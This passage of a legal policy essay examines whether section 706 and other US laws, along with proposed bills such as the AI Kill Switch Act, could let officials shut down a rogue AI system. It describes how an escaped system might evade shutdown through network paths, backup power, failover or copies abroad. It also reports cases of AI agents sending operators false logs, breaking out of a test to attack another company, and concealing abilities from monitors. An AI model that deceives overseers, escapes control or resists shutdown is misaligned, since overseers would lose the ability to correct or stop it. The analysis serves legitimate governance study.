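The government owes the owner money if a department runs the campus for a week, but it may owe nothing if a president closes it for a year. Officials who only want an AI system to stop would therefore have a financial reason to close the campus and keep their own people out of the building. The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* describes a bill that would have required payment to both providers and their customers after any shutdown under section 706, but Congress has not enacted it.

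### What an order might fail to stop

A lawful order might still not stop the computing. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, sets out six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control: detecting it, disconnecting it voluntarily, having the developer shut the model down, shutting the data centre, forcing network companies to cut it off, and cutting its power. Section 706 could in principle support an order to shut the data centre or cut its network links.

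Cutting the network links would be harder than it sounds. Officials would have to reach every company that connects the campus, possibly including the operators of internet exchanges, and Colgan and colleagues warn that missing any path would be a problem. On the imagined campus, closing three carriers' fibre would leave the fourth carrier's connection open. In a table, they describe the legal authorities for forced disconnection as "ill-suited, untested, or both". The entry does not name a specific law, but "untested" fairly describes the wire clause.

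Section 706 gives the president no authority over an electricity company's supply, and the white paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports that officials might eventually get a court order, but that an AI agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

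Even a data centre cut off from the grid may keep running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this happened. The government now relies on this ability. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave in July. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that another federal order in October let an electricity distributor direct large customers to switch to backup power. If the owner of a campus refused to close it, officials would probably have to go in and turn off the generators themselves.

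The work could also move. Cloud software often shifts customers to another region automatically when a site fails, so a program might relocate within minutes of the campus closing. Powerful AI systems already run across many computers, and Axios points out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that they have no single plug to pull. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so many smaller sites could host a copy. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) write in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

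Some of those sites would be abroad. Courts presume that American laws apply only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the wire clause does not clearly let a president close a data centre in Ireland. The president could pressure an American company that owned it, but would need the Irish government's help if the owner was foreign.

Where section 706 applies, the president could act without asking a judge first. This is its one real advantage over the court route that Colgan and colleagues consider most realistic. But it would be little use in the white paper's main example, in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, while sending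 the firm false logs. A shutdown might be urgent, but no foreign state is involved, so a president would have no honest basis for proclaiming a threat of war.

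## Proposals to repeal, limit or replace the power

Since 2020, some members of Congress have proposed repealing or limiting the powers in section 706, mainly because they fear an internet shutdown. Others have proposed giving the government a separate power, usable in peacetime, to stop dangerous AI systems. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

### Repeal

Access Now called for repeal in August 2020, soon after President Trump's emergency orders against TikTok and WeChat. The group argued that a president who would declare an emergency over two apps on little public evidence might declare another to shut down the internet, perhaps during protests over a disputed election. It also objects to shutdowns in principle, saying they cut people off from healthcare and education and are disproportionate to almost any threat.

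The next month, Senators Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters introduced the *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* in the U.S. Senate. Representatives Tulsi Gabbard and Thomas Massie sponsored the House version, according to a news release republished by beSpacific. The bill would have removed subsections (c) to (g), including the radio and wire clauses, and so stopped a president from using section 706 to close or seize a data centre.

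It would have left the criminal penalties in place, along with the priority clause, which worries Conaty most.

The main objection to repeal is that the government may need to act quickly in a real attack. Peters answered that the bill would not stop the government from "effectively responding to actual emergencies or attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Peters and Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Unplug Internet ‘Kill Switch’*). He did not name the laws the government would use instead. The Senate bill never left committee, and BillTrack50 (2020) lists it as dead on December 31, 2020.

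Paul put the same repeal into a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *REPUBLIC Act* (2024), under which most national emergencies would end after 30 days unless Congress approved them. This bill got further than the earlier one. The Homeland Security committee passed it in September 2024, according to the Office of Sen. Rand Paul's *HSGAC Passes Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan REPUBLIC Act* (2024), and Peters reported it to the full Senate on December 19. That Congress ended two weeks later without enacting it.

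### Limits

Representatives Anna Eshoo and Morgan Griffith introduced the Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act in October 2020. It would have kept the power but allowed the president to use section 706 only against an "imminent and specific threat" to human life or national security. The action would also have had to be narrowly tailored and the least restrictive way to deal with the threat.

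*The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Rep. Anna Eshoo, explains the bill's short deadlines. An order to seize a data centre would lapse after 12 hours unless the president had sent written notice to the four party leaders in Congress and to specified senior officials. Congress would have 48 hours to approve the seizure, starting when the third of those leaders received the notice. Approval would require three-fifths of each house, including at least a quarter of the minority party's members. If Congress refused, the president could not issue the order again in the same circumstances.

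Under the bill, Congress would have approved the action by joint resolution, which goes to the president for signature. This avoided the constitutional problem with the wire clause's check, a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The bill's limits would also have applied to the priority clause, which the repeal bill would not have changed.

The requirement in Eshoo's bill to use the least restrictive means could have made it hard to issue a valid order against a data centre. If one customer's program was dangerous, the least restrictive order would have been to stop only that program. But the Senate committee doubted in 2010 that section 706 allows such narrow orders, and the bill said it did not expand the president's authority. A court might therefore have rejected a narrow order as unauthorised and a broader one as too restrictive.

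Opponents could also say that 48 hours is too short during an attack, when members of Congress may be unable to travel. The bill would have allowed an extension if a chamber could not meet in time and all four leaders or their designees agreed. Despite its earlier call for repeal, Access Now wrote favourably about the bill in *Shutting down the internet shouldn't be so easy*. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act of 2020* (2020).

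The U.S. House of Representatives' *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025), a bill that Representative Brendan Boyle introduced in September 2025, would make a smaller change. It would require a president to declare a national emergency before using the radio or wire clause. It would also create a procedure for Congress to approve, by joint resolution, such emergencies and the particular powers the president wanted to use. This would close the gap that lets a proclaimed threat of war under the wire clause continue for years without a vote. WTFVote's *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025) lists no action since the House referred the bill to its committees.

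Representative Paul Gosar's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), offered to the annual defence bill that August, would instead have barred a president from spending federal funds to use the radio or wire clause. The ban would probably have covered closure as well as seizure, because officials would have to draft and enforce even a low-cost closure order on paid time.

The three proposals in Conaty's article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law concern the priority clause. He would define "war" by reference to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that requires presidents to report to Congress when they send forces into hostilities. This could discourage abuse, because a president who cited hostilities to justify orders to carriers would find it harder to deny that the Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorised fighting had started to run. But presidents have read "hostilities"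 narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that months of air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities.

Conaty would also add free speech protections modelled on section 326, and fast review in the D.C. Circuit modelled on the Act's rules for appeals by FCC licensees. Fast review would also help data centre owners, since the 1919 cable case became moot before the Supreme Court could rule on it. For owners to benefit, Congress would have to extend the reform to the wire clause and let companies without an FCC licence use it.

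### The case for keeping it

Hardly anyone has published a full defence of section 706 as it stands. The Office of Rep. Eshoo comes closest, conceding that a president might eventually need such a power as more infrastructure and everyday devices go online. The officials who told Congress in 2010 and 2011 that the existing law was adequate evidently held a similar view.

A fuller defence would begin with speed, because a president can use the wire clause without going to a judge. The clause applies whatever a company's size or type of software. It also allows the government to keep a facility running, which a power to shut facilities down does not. If the owner of an important switching centre fled or sided with an enemy in a war, a department could install its own managers and keep the telephones working.

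This is a good argument for keeping a power over communications networks. It is weaker for data centres, because it is unclear whether the clause covers servers. A company that doubted the order was lawful would probably go to court at once, and its staff might refuse to cooperate in the meantime. A president would act faster under a narrower law that clearly covered data centres.

A limited power can also let a president act quickly. The REPUBLIC Act would have let a president act immediately and seek Congress's approval afterwards, and its 30-day period would not have started until Congress could meet.

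### A power written for AI

The *AI Kill Switch Act* is the most detailed proposal for a new power to stop AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It does not mention section 706 and would leave it unchanged.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that operate such a system and offer it to others, and that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year. Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop its system from answering requests, suspend particular users, and shut down the whole system.

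The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things after a "covered incident", acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first, and the order would have to be proportionate. Covered incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
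- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, whereas the ordinary maximum fine for a company that defies a section 706 order is $200,000.

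The bill's trigger may be too narrow to cover an expected emergency. The bill allows an emergency order only when the Secretary determines that an incident "has occurred", although an opinion piece on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), describes it as dealing with an "imminent or catastrophic-risk event". Officials who expected a serious attack the next day would have to find that the system had already done something on the bill's list.

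The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". This exclusion could matter in a case like the one OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of the company's AI agents found a way to communicate during an internal test and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could argue that all this happened during a test, but the government would reply that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of one. The published draft is dated July 13, before the disclosure, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

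Orders under the bill would go to AI companies. A landlord renting space to an AI company would not have to do anything, and no department could take over the building. The bill would also have little effect in the Brown University white paper's main example, where a mid-sized firm runs an adapted model on rented machines, because the firm probably earns less than $500 million from AI. It would not affect models whose weights anyone can download, as Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledged in an interview on his office's website.

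PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as in committee. Like Boyle's bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Three broader proposals would let the government block dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. As Transformer describes them, the proposals mainly give the government powers over models and their developers.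 A power to block a release would not necessarily stop a system already running.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support the idea behind such bills. They think the major questions doctrine means Congress must pass new laws before agencies can require approval for AI models. They concede that existing emergency powers may be enough "in a true emergency", but would rather prevent one.

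### The export order of June 2026

The government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models without using section 706. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It provided a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

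According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It trained a new safeguard against the method and restored access in stages by July 1.

Export controls normally require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, so an order about exports could affect Anthropic's staff in California.

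It is less clear that using a model over the internet is an export, because the user receives answers but never the model. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that providing computing capacity over the internet was generally not an export. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks the export rules are a plausible basis for the order but that it is unsettled whether remote use counts as an export. He also objects that no independent standard or process governed the decision. The department never published the order or its precise legal basis, and access returned before any court ruled on the order.

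The order did not apply to data centres, so Anthropic kept control of its machines and could have used them for other models. It could also have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. Export controls would therefore be a poor way to stop a company from training a model in Ohio with American staff, and they give the government no right to use the company's chips.

### Emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act

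The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law at issue in the tariff case, lets a president block transactions and freeze property during a declared national emergency. The threat must come largely from abroad, and the property must involve some foreign interest.

A president could use this law to freeze a Chinese company's data centre in Virginia. The owner could not sell the site, and American firms could not supply it with chips or maintenance without permission, so it might soon have to close. But the government could not run it. Since 2001 the law has also allowed the president to confiscate property when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, but only if the property belongs to foreign persons, organisations or countries involved in the hostilities or attack.

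An American owner is harder to target but not immune. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because foreigners had a beneficial interest in them. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Dr. Paul Highlights Abuses of Presidential Emergency Powers*, Paul warns that a president could freeze American citizens' bank accounts. The original REPUBLIC Act would have banned using this law against Americans and American companies. A later Senate committee version would instead have required a warrant to freeze their property, and given them notice and a full court review. An AI company with a few foreign shareholders would have a good argument that its data centre is American property, but it might have to make it after its banks had stopped processing payments.

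A president can also use the 1977 law against a data centre's customers. In 2020 the Commerce Department issued rules under Trump's TikTok order that would have barred American companies from hosting the app or carrying its traffic. Two federal judges blocked the rules, largely because the law does not let a president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". That exception would help a data centre that hosts videos or news more than one that trains AI models.

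The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly useful to a government that wants computing power. It lets a president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. For example, the Defense Department could use it to order time on 50,000 AI chips from a cloud company, which would have to fill that order ahead of those from commercial customers. The company would still run the data centre, and the government would pay it under the contract.

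The Defense Production Act also lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Officials might argue that this power lets them move chips away from a training run they considered dangerous. That would be a novel use of a law meant to increase defence supplies, and a court might not accept it. President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 to make companies report large AI models and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

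The Defense Production Act originally let a president requisition equipment and facilities needed for defence, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A data centre owner could argue from this history that Congress deliberately gave up a general power to seize industrial property, and that courts should not read that power into a clause on wire communication. The government would answer that Congress left that clause in force.

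### What the choice of laws suggests

Congress might have little reason to consider new powers to stop AI systems if section 706 already let a president close an AI data centre. Lieu gives some support to the argument that it does not. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, he says it is imperative that the government "has the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, which implies that it lacks them now.

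A lawmaker could think that section 706 covers data centres and still want a better law. The AI Kill Switch Act would work without a war, allow an order against a single user and provide a route to court. The three senators behind the 2010 cybersecurity bill proposed it even though they said section 706 already gave the president a stronger power. Paul's office describes the Communications Act as giving a president power to "control computer systems", and Gabbard used almost the same words in 2020. Both were campaigning for repeal, so they had a reason to describe the power as broadly as possible.

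The bills are better evidence that lawmakers think section 706 is a bad tool for AI than that they think it does not apply. Many lawmakers may never have considered whether it applies. A court would give either inference little weight, because the Supreme Court has called the views of a later Congress a "hazardous basis" for inferring what an earlier one meant.

The Commerce Department's choice of export controls in June is not much better evidence, because officials who were certain that section 706 covered data centres might well have made the same choice. Export controls did not require the president to proclaim a threat of war or the government to pay compensation, and the export law exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary review of agency action. The controls also suited the government's stated worry about who could use the models.

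Perez argues that American law regulates AI agents without specifying who has the power to halt them. He surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping AI in only seven. His proposed reforms include an emergency authority "to order interruption at the infrastructure layer", meaning the computers and networks that AI systems run on.

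The wire clause of Section 706 almost certainly covers the internet exchanges and carriers' lines that AI agents need to reach other computers, so it would go too far to say that no law in force covers the infrastructure layer. A survey of AI instruments could easily miss Section 706 because it is not an AI law. Perez is still right about an AI system that escapes control in peacetime, when the wire clause would not be available.

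Even then, a new legal power might not be enough. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop AI agents, rather than the legal authority.
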